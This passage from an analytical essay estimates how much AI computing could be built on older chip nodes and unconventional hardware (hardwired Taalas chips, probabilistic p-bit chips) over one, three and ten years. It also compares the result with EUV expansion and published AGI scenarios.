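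Taalas has not said how many users one HC1 can serve at full speed, but its costs give a clue. The Kaitchup's *Taalas HC1* puts them at about 0.75 cents per million tokens. At 17,000 tokens a second, that comes to $4,000 a year, a plausible cost for one card, so 17,000 is probably close to the card's total output. A rough comparison with Rubin follows:

- Each token takes about 16 billion operations (two for each of 8 billion weights).
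- If Rubin reaches 10% of its 4-bit peak, as Huawei's processors did when generating text, it produces about 220,000 tokens a second, or 110,000 per die.
- The HC1 therefore does about a sixth as much as a Rubin die.
- A server with ten HC1 cards draws 2,500 W. Adding 25% for losses and cooling gives 54 tokens per joule, compared with 56 for Rubin.

For users who can wait, hardwiring thus gets less output from a 7 nm-class wafer than a very good programmable chip would, and that chip would reach an estimated quarter of Rubin's output per wafer. But hardwiring needs no HBM and about a quarter of the power. For users who want very fast answers, it easily outperforms GPUs, because their output falls sharply when they have to generate each answer quickly.

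Claims about larger models are harder to judge. Taalas's figure of about 12,000 tokens a second per user for DeepSeek-R1 comes from a simulation. SemiAnalysis reports over 700 for Jalapeño, OpenAI's programmable chip, so the hardwired system would be about 17 times as fast. But if the hardwired system served only one user at a time, it would produce fewer total tokens a second than six H100s in the CloudMatrix comparison. The economics depend on how many users' tokens the chips can process at once.

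### Dies for a large model

Like an analog chip with fixed weights, a hardwired system needs room for the whole model. The table lists how many dies each model would need, which is its size divided by the number of weights that fit on a die. The largest model, Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max, has 2.4 trillion parameters, according to Latent Space (2026).

| Design | Weights per die | DeepSeek-R1 | One trillion weights | Qwen3.8-Max |
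|---|---|---|---|---|
| HC1, 6 nm | 8 billion | 84 dies | 125 | 300 |
| Liu and colleagues, 5 nm | 7.5 billion | 90 | 134 | 320 |
| HC2, planned | 20 billion | 34 | 50 | 120 |
| HC1 moved to 28 nm | 1.5 billion | 460 | 690 | 1,650 |

The last row uses TSMC's density figures for a typical chip, so it is only a rough guide to read-only memory.

At HC1's density, all of DeepSeek-R1 would fit on about one and a half wafers before allowing for defects, whereas Groq's SRAM chips would take 42 wafers. A hardwired version at 28 nm would still take only about eight, but it would use almost nine times as much energy as at 7 nm for the same work.

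### New masks for every model

Every die in the system holds different weights, so in principle each needs its own set of masks. A full set costs about $30 million at 5 nm, and Liu and colleagues estimate that hardwiring GPT-oss 120B directly would take over 200 sets and cost $6 billion. Their wiring method shrinks the model to 16 chips and puts the weights in the upper wiring layers, so the chips can share 60 of their 70 masks, including all the EUV ones. Together, these changes reduce the cost of the masks to $65 million.

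Including design, wafers, testing and packaging, the first system would cost $184 million, and each later change of weights would cost $44 million. A first system for DeepSeek-V3, which is the same size as R1, would cost $353 million, and one for the trillion-parameter Kimi K2 would cost $462 million.

Taalas changes only two metal layers on each die for a new model. Liu and colleagues' figures imply a cost of about $230,000 per mask for a weight update. If each layer takes one mask at that price, DeepSeek-R1 on 34 HC2 dies would need 68 new masks, costing about $16 million. Taalas can go from a finished model to working cards in two months, while an ordinary new chip takes nearly a year.

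Liu and colleagues calculate that a rack of eight systems would be 8.6 times as cost-effective as 10,000 H100s, even with new weights every year. This depends on a very weak baseline of 45 tokens a second for each H100. In the CloudMatrix comparison, an H100 produced 2,172 tokens a second on DeepSeek-R1, a much larger model. At that rate, about 920 H100s could match the rack's throughput. At Liu and colleagues' prices, those H100s would cost $49 million over three years, compared with $186 million for the rack, or $275 million with yearly weight updates.

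One rack would therefore lose money. A company would need at least four racks to break even with fixed weights, or six with yearly updates, because extra copies add some cost but need no new masks. Six racks could generate a trillion tokens a day, so only a heavily used model would justify them.

### Would a post-AGI world suit hardwired chips?

Hardwiring a model is worth the cost when a company runs very many copies of it and rarely changes it. A post-AGI world would probably run that many copies, and even the $462 million cost of hardwiring a trillion-parameter model is less than 1% of the cost of a one-gigawatt build-out.

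It is much less likely to have stable models, because developers already replace them quickly. Tencent released the 295-billion-parameter Hy3 in July 2026. By 29 August it had previewed the 770-billion-parameter Hy4, according to *Introducing Hy4 Preview* (Willison, 2026). A chip for Hy3 with a two-month lead time would have arrived at about the same time as Hy4.

If newer models do the same work with less computing, a hardwired chip gradually loses its lead over programmable chips, which can run the new models:

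**years of advantage = log(efficiency lead) ÷ log(yearly improvement in models)**

Bajic says the HC1 uses a tenth of the power of existing hardware. If models needed a third as much computing each year for the same work, a tenfold lead would last about two years. If AGI sped up research until models needed only a tenth as much each year, the lead would last one year, and manufacturing would take two months of that. An argument for hardwired chips is therefore weaker if it assumes very rapid AI progress.

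Short lifetimes also waste wafers. A programmable chip that runs for five years does five times as much work as an equally fast chip that its owner retires after one year. If future models learn during use by changing their weights, a hardwired chip can incorporate those changes only through small add-on weights, which the HC1 supports.

An old model still has some value after a better one appears, though, and routine work may not need the best model. Jon Peddie Research's *AMD buys Taalas and a very different idea about AI inference* argues that customers may accept a one-model chip for an important, stable part of their work if the rest of the system stays programmable. AMD (2026) agreed in August to buy Taalas and plans to combine Taalas's technology with its own programmable GPUs.

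Hardwired chips can't train models, and they suit research poorly because researchers constantly change their models. In the three-year example, they might take over up to a tenth of the work of running models, mainly for small models and uses that need very fast answers. That share is a judgment, and it could be much larger if one model stayed in use for several years.

### How noise becomes a sample

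A probabilistic bit, or p-bit, is a circuit that fluctuates randomly between 0 and 1. Its input controls how often it is 1:

**probability of 1 = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−input))**

The p-bit is 1 half the time when its input is 0, and about 73% of the time when its input is 1. In a network, each p-bit's input depends on its neighbours' current values and on the strength of its connections to them, called couplings.

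Two p-bits tend to copy each other if each gets an input of 1 when the other is 1 and an input of −1 when the other is 0. If they take turns updating, they settle into a distribution in which both are 0 about 37% of the time, both are 1 about 37% of the time, and each of the two mismatched combinations occurs about 13% of the time. Reading the pair at any moment after that gives a random sample from the distribution.

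A larger network can represent an image, with p-bits for its pixels. Training adjusts the couplings until the network's likely patterns look like the training images. An ordinary processor can do the same sampling, but it has to calculate each probability and generate each random number.

### What the developers have built

Extropic (2025), an American start-up, tested its p-bit circuits on a chip, X0, which it describes as too small to be commercially useful. Its image-generation work that year used a "denoising thermodynamic model", which turns random pixels into a picture, such as a digit, over several steps. *From One to One Billion* (Extropic, 2026) reports that this work and a drug-discovery study showed savings of several orders of magnitude over GPUs. Those savings are projections for a chip like the later Z1, not X0. Extropic now claims up to 10,000 times the energy efficiency of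 GPUs "for the right workloads".

Z1 is much larger than X0, with 269,568 p-bits on a die less than 12 mm across. Each p-bit connects to 16 neighbours. The chip updates p-bits in groups whose members aren't directly connected, so a whole group can change at once. It should generate more than 50 million samples a second using less than a watt. Extropic had finished the design by summer 2026 and planned early access for 2027, along with a cluster of a billion p-bits.

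Scale has been the main obstacle for the whole field. Until recently, no probabilistic computer had used more than one chip, according to UC Santa Barbara's *Programmable Probabilistic Computer with 1,000,000 p-bits*. Extropic also has to arrange manufacturing in the United States, and in July it signed a letter of intent for up to $75 million in government funding to do so (Extropic, 2026).

Normal Computing, another start-up, has a working test chip, CN101, for generating images and video. *Developing a world-first thermodynamic computing chip* (2026), by ARIA, the British research agency that funds the project, reports that the chip produced data in its first test in August 2025. The company's roadmap targets a 1,000-fold energy saving, but ARIA gives no measured saving. ARIA says it is still unclear how far the approach can scale or whether it will work across different models.

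### Why language models are harder

The savings on small images don't carry over directly to language models, partly because of size. Extropic's planned cluster of about 3,700 chips would have a billion p-bits, each with 16 neighbours. Each link joins two p-bits, so the cluster would have 8 billion links, about as many as Llama 3.1 8B has weights. Taalas fits those weights on one die. The cluster's capacity may be even smaller, since Extropic lists only 215,904 coupling parameters for each Z1, a tenth of its 2.2 million links. Loading new couplings for each part of a model would reduce the number of chips but bring back the memory traffic.

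The connections are a poor match too. Neighbouring pixels are closely related, so an image model can do well with short links, but each neuron in an ordinary language model takes thousands of inputs.

Language models also need multi-bit numbers at most steps, while a p-bit gives only a random 0 or 1. Averaging 256 independent samples from a p-bit that is 1 half the time leaves a typical error of about 3 percentage points, roughly enough for a 4-bit number. Each additional bit of precision takes four times as many samples.

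Extropic's *Z1T* (2026) proposes changing the language model to fit the chip. Z1T models use 4-bit weights and only four incoming connections per output. They replace ordinary attention with a version that mainly uses nearby words. Groups of p-bits represent numbers as averages, and conventional programmable chips called FPGAs handle the operations that Z1 can't.

Extropic estimates that this would cut energy use more than 100-fold compared with an H100. That is far less than the 10,000-fold claim, and it would still require the digital part to use less than 1% of the H100's energy. Extropic has trained Z1T models at several sizes and found that they improve with scale much as ordinary models do. A fair test would compare a Z1T model running on real chips with an ordinary model that gives equally good answers, running on a current GPU that serves many users.

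Probabilistic chips should therefore add nothing to the 100 gigawatts in the three-year example. In the 2030s they could take over some image and video generation, along with optimisation and scientific sampling, together perhaps a few per cent of AI work. They could take a larger share only if language models designed for sparse, noisy hardware matched the best ordinary ones.

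## Test a whole scenario

A scenario with enough wafers can still fail if its chips arrive too late. The last part of the calculation is therefore to estimate how long each step takes and how much AGI could shorten it.

### How long each route takes

The table gives typical times for the steps from decision to volume production. The last column is a judgment about an AGI that is very good at engineering but has few robots at first.

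| Step | Usual time | Which routes need it | What AGI could change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip design | 1–2 years | All | Could fall to a few months |
| Masks | Weeks | All | Little |
| One wafer run | About 3 months | All | Perhaps half, if the wafers get priority |
| Correcting the design and raising yield | 6–9 months on a familiar process, 1–2 years on a new one | All | Fewer runs, but each still takes weeks |
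| Software | Months to years | All | Nearly all of it |
| Packaging equipment | 7–9 months | All, at scale | Faster planning and installation |
| Lithography machines | A year or more from order | New fabs | Little in the first year or two |
| Fab building and ramp-up | 2–3 years | New fabs | Some, and more with robots |
| New materials and devices | Several years | Unconventional chips | Faster experiments, but parts still have to age |

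Wafer runs are hard to speed up. A fab usually needs a day or more for each lithography layer, so a wafer with 70 layers takes about three months. Wafers spend much of that time waiting between machines, though priority wafers can skip the wait. AGI could also try many variations in one run, but an experiment that depends on the previous result has to wait for it. Simulation can't yet replace these runs, because thousands of steps affect each other and some defects appear only at full production.

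Diverting an existing fab is the quickest way to get new processors. With AGI, the design might take two months, the masks one, and three six-week priority runs another four or five. The total would be about eight months, compared with two years or more today. Packaging lines could expand in roughly the same time.

A new DUV fab might take 18 months to two years to build instead of two to three years. CXMT's cleanrooms already take only 12 months, and a new fab can copy a process that works elsewhere. The builder would have to order the lithography machines almost at the start.

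Unconventional chips take longest, and three to five years would be fast even with AGI. Their developers need a process with a good yield, and then evidence that the chips stay accurate for months.

### How fast could fabs grow?

The cautious case assumes an AGI that does all digital office work at ten times human speed. It would analyse defects, plan construction and train technicians much faster, but concrete would still need about a month to harden, and equipment would still need weeks of testing. Humanoid robots would add little inside a modern fab, because purpose-built machines already move the wafers and people mostly do repairs. On this view, AGI might raise the growth rate of capacity at 7 nm and below by only 20–30%, from SEMI's forecast of 14% a year to about 17 or 18%. After three years, the world would have roughly a tenth more of this capacity than without AGI.

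The physical delays are real, but they don't imply the 20–30% figure, which is a guess. The baseline is also a forecast of what companies will choose to build, which can be far less than they could build. Under ASML's July 2026 plans, which assume no AGI, the world's EUV fleet should grow by about 25% a year in 2027 and 2028. That is already faster than capacity grows in the cautious case, even with AGI, although newer chips also need more EUV layers.

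Companies have the money to build more. According to *Thoughts on the AI buildout*, Nvidia's earnings in 2025 alone could pay for everything TSMC invested in the previous three years. CNAS reports that five large American technology companies plan to invest almost $700 billion in 2026, mostly in AI infrastructure. Chipmakers' doubt about future demand is a bigger constraint, and AGI would remove much of that doubt.

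Investors have been cautious for a similar reason. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates that each tenfold increase in computing scale adds about a year to the time between starting a project and using it. Investors prefer to see returns from one increase before paying for the next. AGI would make the returns more certain, but it wouldn't remove the construction time.

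The cautious case is also wrong about where robots would help. They would help more in building fabs and making parts for the machines than in running a fab that is already automated. Skilled labour is scarce there, as Patel's guess of fewer than a thousand specialists at Zeiss suggests. In *Scaling Limits to AI Chip Production*, Negele, Heim and Ruschhaupt also identify human capital as the bottleneck. They think manufacturing capacity alone is unlikely to allow more than 10³⁶ operations in total by 2034. That limit is too high to be useful here, because a gigawatt of Rubin running at its 16-bit peak does about 4 × 10²⁸ operations a year, and reaching the limit would take 25 million gigawatt-years.

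The case for much faster growth rests on machines that build more machines. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025) divides this into stages. First, AI directs human workers, which could raise physical output about tenfold:

- Better instructions make each worker about twice as productive.
- Better management makes firms about three times as productive.
- People who lose office jobs take up manual work, which doubles the workforce.

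Then robots replace the workers, and the stock of robots and factories doubles in about a year. As robots and factories get cheaper to make, each doubling takes less time. Forethought estimates the doubling time partly by comparing a factory's yearly output with the value of its equipment and buildings. American manufacturers produce about half the value of their physical capital each year, which implies a doubling time of two years before any gains from better management.

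The tenfold gain probably doesn't apply to fabs, which are already highly automated and well run. The doubling time is also longer for fabs if the same method uses the costs and prices from earlier sections:

- **28 nm:** Capacity for one wafer a month costs about $170,000. Twelve wafers a year at $2,500 bring in $30,000, so the fab takes nearly six years to produce its own value.
- **7 nm class:** The capacity costs $200,000–350,000. At the 2020 price of $9,346 a wafer, yearly output is worth $112,000, so the time is two to three years.

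These times would be longer after subtracting the cost of materials and shorter if a shortage raised wafer prices, so they are a rough comparison and not a physical limit.

*AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) calculates growth in more detail, using US government tables of what 402 industries buy from each other. If robots did all the work and the economy reinvested its output, production could double about every year, or in well under two years once construction delays are included. Even a tenfold increase in the cost of robots and computer chips would barely change the result. But the 402 industry categories are too broad to show a shortage of one part, such as EUV mirrors, and the United States imports its EUV machines. Forethought acknowledges that one slow-growing type of equipment could hold back everything else.

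It is also uncertain when the robots would be ready. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026) points out that companies can copy software but have to build each robot. In Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra expects that AI systems will fairly soon be able to run mines, factories and fabs without people, while the journalist Timothy B. Lee thinks such systems may never exist.

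Over a three-year scenario, the two sides differ less than you would expect from their growth rates. Binder expects the economy's first doubling to take several years because today's factories make few robots or machine tools. Electricity generation would take about four years to double, then another two to double again. The disagreement matters much more over ten years, when growth of 18% a year multiplies capacity by about five and a doubling every two years multiplies it by 32.

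### What published scenarios assume

The best-known scenario, *AI 2027*, doesn't need older nodes. Dean's *Compute Forecast* (2025) estimates that the world's AI computing will grow 2.25-fold a year, from the equivalent of 10 million H100s in early 2025 to 100 million at the end of 2027. More efficient chips contribute 1.35-fold a year, and greater production contributes 1.65-fold. Packaging and HBM limit production at first. Dean expects a shortage of wafers to slow production growth to about 1.25-fold a year after 2027.

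The forecast's minimum chip performance is slightly below that of an A100, so it includes good 7 nm chips but would exclude the 28 nm chip estimated earlier. SMIC's production grows, but its chips stay years behind in efficiency. AI designs some of the chips, but this raises their average efficiency in 2027 by only about 9%. The rapid progress in *AI 2027* comes mainly from better software. So far the hardware forecast has been slightly high. It predicted 18 million H100 equivalents by the end of 2025, while Epoch AI's estimate is more than 15 million.

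Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, part of a newer scenario, checks its result directly against EUV capacity. It estimates that the world will have about 370 gigawatts of AI computing by 2031, up from 30 at the start of the scenario. Using Patel's figures, it calculates that EUV machines could support at most 780–870 gigawatts from 2026 onwards, or 390–430 if AI gets half of their output. The forecast increase would use 80–90% of AI's half. Growth slows to 1.25-fold a year by 2031, when about 75 gigawatts are added. The 100 extra gigawatts in the running example would more than double that year's addition.

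In the same forecast, China has about 11.5% of the world's AI computing measured in gigawatts, but only about 5% measured in H100 equivalents. Its systems therefore need about 2.5 times as much power as everyone else's for the same peak computing. That is close to the power gap between Huawei's CloudMatrix and Nvidia's Blackwell rack, although China's total also includes Nvidia chips.

*A 2032 Takeoff Story* does use an older node, 7 nm, as a stopgap until China can mass-produce EUV machines. China triples its chip subsidies to $120 billion a year and advances through lithography twice as fast as ASML did. By late 2027 it can mass-produce DUV machines good enough for 7 nm, although the scenario's own summary puts this in 2028–2030. It uses its lead in robots to expand chip production only after it has better lithography, and it reaches mass production of EUV machines between 2030 and 2032.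 After talking to experts, the author now considers the lithography dates optimistic, at about the 30th percentile.

### The combined calculation

In the running example, the goal is 100 Rubin-equivalent gigawatts a year without EUV. The table multiplies the earlier ranges, using 55,000 wafers per gigawatt of Rubin. It also includes a ten-year case in which the number of 7 nm-class wafers grows from its three-year level, by 18% a year at the low end and by doubling every two years at the high end.

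| | One year, existing fabs | Three years, new DUV fabs and packaging | Ten years, unconventional hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 nm-class wafers a year | 0.5–3 million | 1.8–9 million | 6–100 million |
| Computing per wafer, relative to Rubin | 0.1–0.25 | 0.1–0.44 | 0.25–0.44 |
| System efficiency, relative to Rubin | 0.5–0.9 | 0.5–0.9 | 0.9 |
| Product, in Rubin-equivalent GW | 0.5–12 | 2–65 | 25–720 |
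| First limit at the high end | Packaging | Memory | Power |
| Result after that limit | 0.5–4 | 2–34 | 25–260 |
| GW of systems at the high end | 18 | 90–150 | 670 |

All the results are yearly rates of production. The lowest and highest figures require every factor to push the result in the same direction, so something in between is more likely. The midpoints, calculated as geometric means, are about 1, 8 and 80 gigawatts. The table leaves out 28 nm wafers, which would add little computing for the power they use.

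**After one year**, the number of wafers is the most uncertain factor, with a sixfold range. But at the high end, packaging capacity runs out first. If older chips got half of TSMC's expected interposer wafers in 2027, they would have a third of what they need, and the result would fall from 12 gigawatts to 4. A new chip that takes eight months to reach production would also be produced for only four months of the first year. AGI can do little about either problem within a year, so the result depends largely on existing designs and orders.

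**After three years**, the wafer count and the chip design matter about equally at the low end. At the high end, memory matters more than both. If older chips got half of the new DRAM capacity, or 6.5 million wafers a year, they would have enough memory for 38 gigawatts before communication losses. A very good 7 nm chip would use all of that memory, so an excellent one would add nothing unless it needed less. If the chips needed twice as much memory as Rubin for the same arithmetic, the result would fall from 34 gigawatts to 17.

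**After ten years**, the result depends almost entirely on how fast fabs grow. The two growth rates give wafer counts that differ by a factor of 17. The high count, about 8 million wafers a month, is close to the industry's current capacity for all chips. Patel says no company makes even a million wafers a month on one node. If production doubled every year after the third, it would be more than ten times the high count by year ten.

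Unconventional hardware matters in this case mainly because it could save power. Suppose the world adds a terawatt of power plants a year, as Patel thinks it eventually could, and all of it goes to these systems. After losses and reserves, that would support 670 gigawatts of servers, so an excellent conventional 7 nm chip would provide 260 Rubin-equivalent gigawatts. If hardwired or analog chips did the same work with a quarter of the power, wafers would again be the limit, at 720 Rubin-equivalent gigawatts. Optical links support the system efficiency of 0.9. None of this hardware has yet shown such savings on large models at scale, so a scenario should present the 720 as conditional on those savings, not as a forecast. Conventional chips could also reach 720 if power grew as fast as fabs do at the high end.

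Only the ten-year case can reach 100 gigawatts a year, but EUV capacity may also have grown by then. Under ASML's plans, there should be about 645 EUV machines by the end of 2029, enough for about 180 gigawatts a year if they all made AI chips. If that capacity also doubled every two years, it would support about 2,000 gigawatts by the end of the ten years. The older nodes would add at most about a third to this, with much higher power use.

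A long wait also makes any forecast less reliable. Patel thinks fast AI progress favours the United States, while slow progress would give China time to catch up in chips. But he warns that estimates for 2035 have very large errors. Political choices could create such a wait, as in AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, where the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

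### Would the same effort do more elsewhere?

The strongest objection to building on older nodes is that the same effort could produce more EUV machines. Matching the high three-year result with Rubin would take about 120 extra machines, which would cost $36–48 billion at $300–400 million each. Older nodes would need at least 90 gigawatts of systems, whose buildings and equipment alone would cost about $1 trillion.

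The difficulty is getting the machines in time. A fab has to receive them within about two years to use them by the third year, and 120 machines is more than 60% of ASML's planned output for 2027 and 2028 combined. The older route would need a similar share of ASML's immersion machines, but redirecting machines that are already being made is easier than increasing production by that much. *Weekly AI Bottleneck Intelligence*, an investor newsletter from Capital Regime Intelligence, reports that ASML also plans to increase its capacity to make immersion machines by about 30% in 2027.

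Upgrading EUV machines that fabs already own looks better than either option. If AGI helped make them a third faster, the fleet expected at the end of 2029 could support about 60 more gigawatts a year. If AI used half the fleet, it would gain about 30 gigawatts each year, nearly as much as older chips would add over three years in the high estimate. Other tools and memory production would have to keep pace.

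Better algorithms may do even more. Forethought puts the doubling time of algorithmic efficiency at a year or less. If the world has 200 gigawatts of AI computing, adding 34 gigawatts increases the total by 17%. With a yearly doubling, algorithms would provide the same gain in about 12 weeks without new power plants.

There are three good replies, but each supports a smaller claim than "older nodes can break the ceiling". The first is that companies can pursue these projects in parallel. Once AGI makes engineering cheap, a team working on 7 nm chips needn't take anyone away from EUV or algorithms. Extra chips could also speed up algorithm research, which uses a lot of computing. Dean expects the leading AI company to spend 35% of its computing on research experiments by the end of 2027. But the projects still compete for DRAM, packaging, etching tools and power, so working in parallel helps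 only where the older route uses things the other projects don't need.

Export controls are a better reason to use older nodes, because China can't buy EUV machines. It would have to develop its own, and AI Futures Project's *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress* shows how hard that is. Each of ASML's EUV machines has more than 100,000 components, and the company relies on 5,100 suppliers. It makes sense for China to build 7 nm fabs while it tries. This explains why one country would use older nodes heavily, but it doesn't mean the world's total computing would grow faster than EUV allows.

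Older chips could also take work that tolerates slow links, such as generating training data, which no customer is waiting for. Dean expects the leading company to use 20% of its computing for this. If that share applied to a world total of 200 gigawatts, it would be 40 gigawatts, or about one year's output in the high three-year case. Moving this work to older chips would free the best ones for fast answers and large training runs.

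### Signs that a scenario is inconsistent

- **It treats gigawatts as computing.** A country adds 100 gigawatts of 7 nm systems and keeps up with a rival that adds 100 gigawatts of Rubin.
- **Processors grow but memory doesn't.** Older fabs supply 100 Rubin-equivalent gigawatts a year after three years, while DRAM makers follow their present plans, which add too few wafers.
- **AGI speeds up one kind of machine and not another.** Robots double the output of DUV machines every year, but ASML still makes 110 EUV machines a year in 2035.
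- **The chips arrive before the fab could make them.** AGI arrives in January, construction starts in February, and the new fab's chips train a model in December.
- **A saving in one part becomes a saving for the whole system.** An analog array uses a hundredth of the energy, so the data centre does too, although digital circuits still handle attention and conversation data.
- **Old chips stay valuable after the shortage ends.** AGI makes leading-edge chips cheap and plentiful, but companies keep building 28 nm systems that need 20 times the power.
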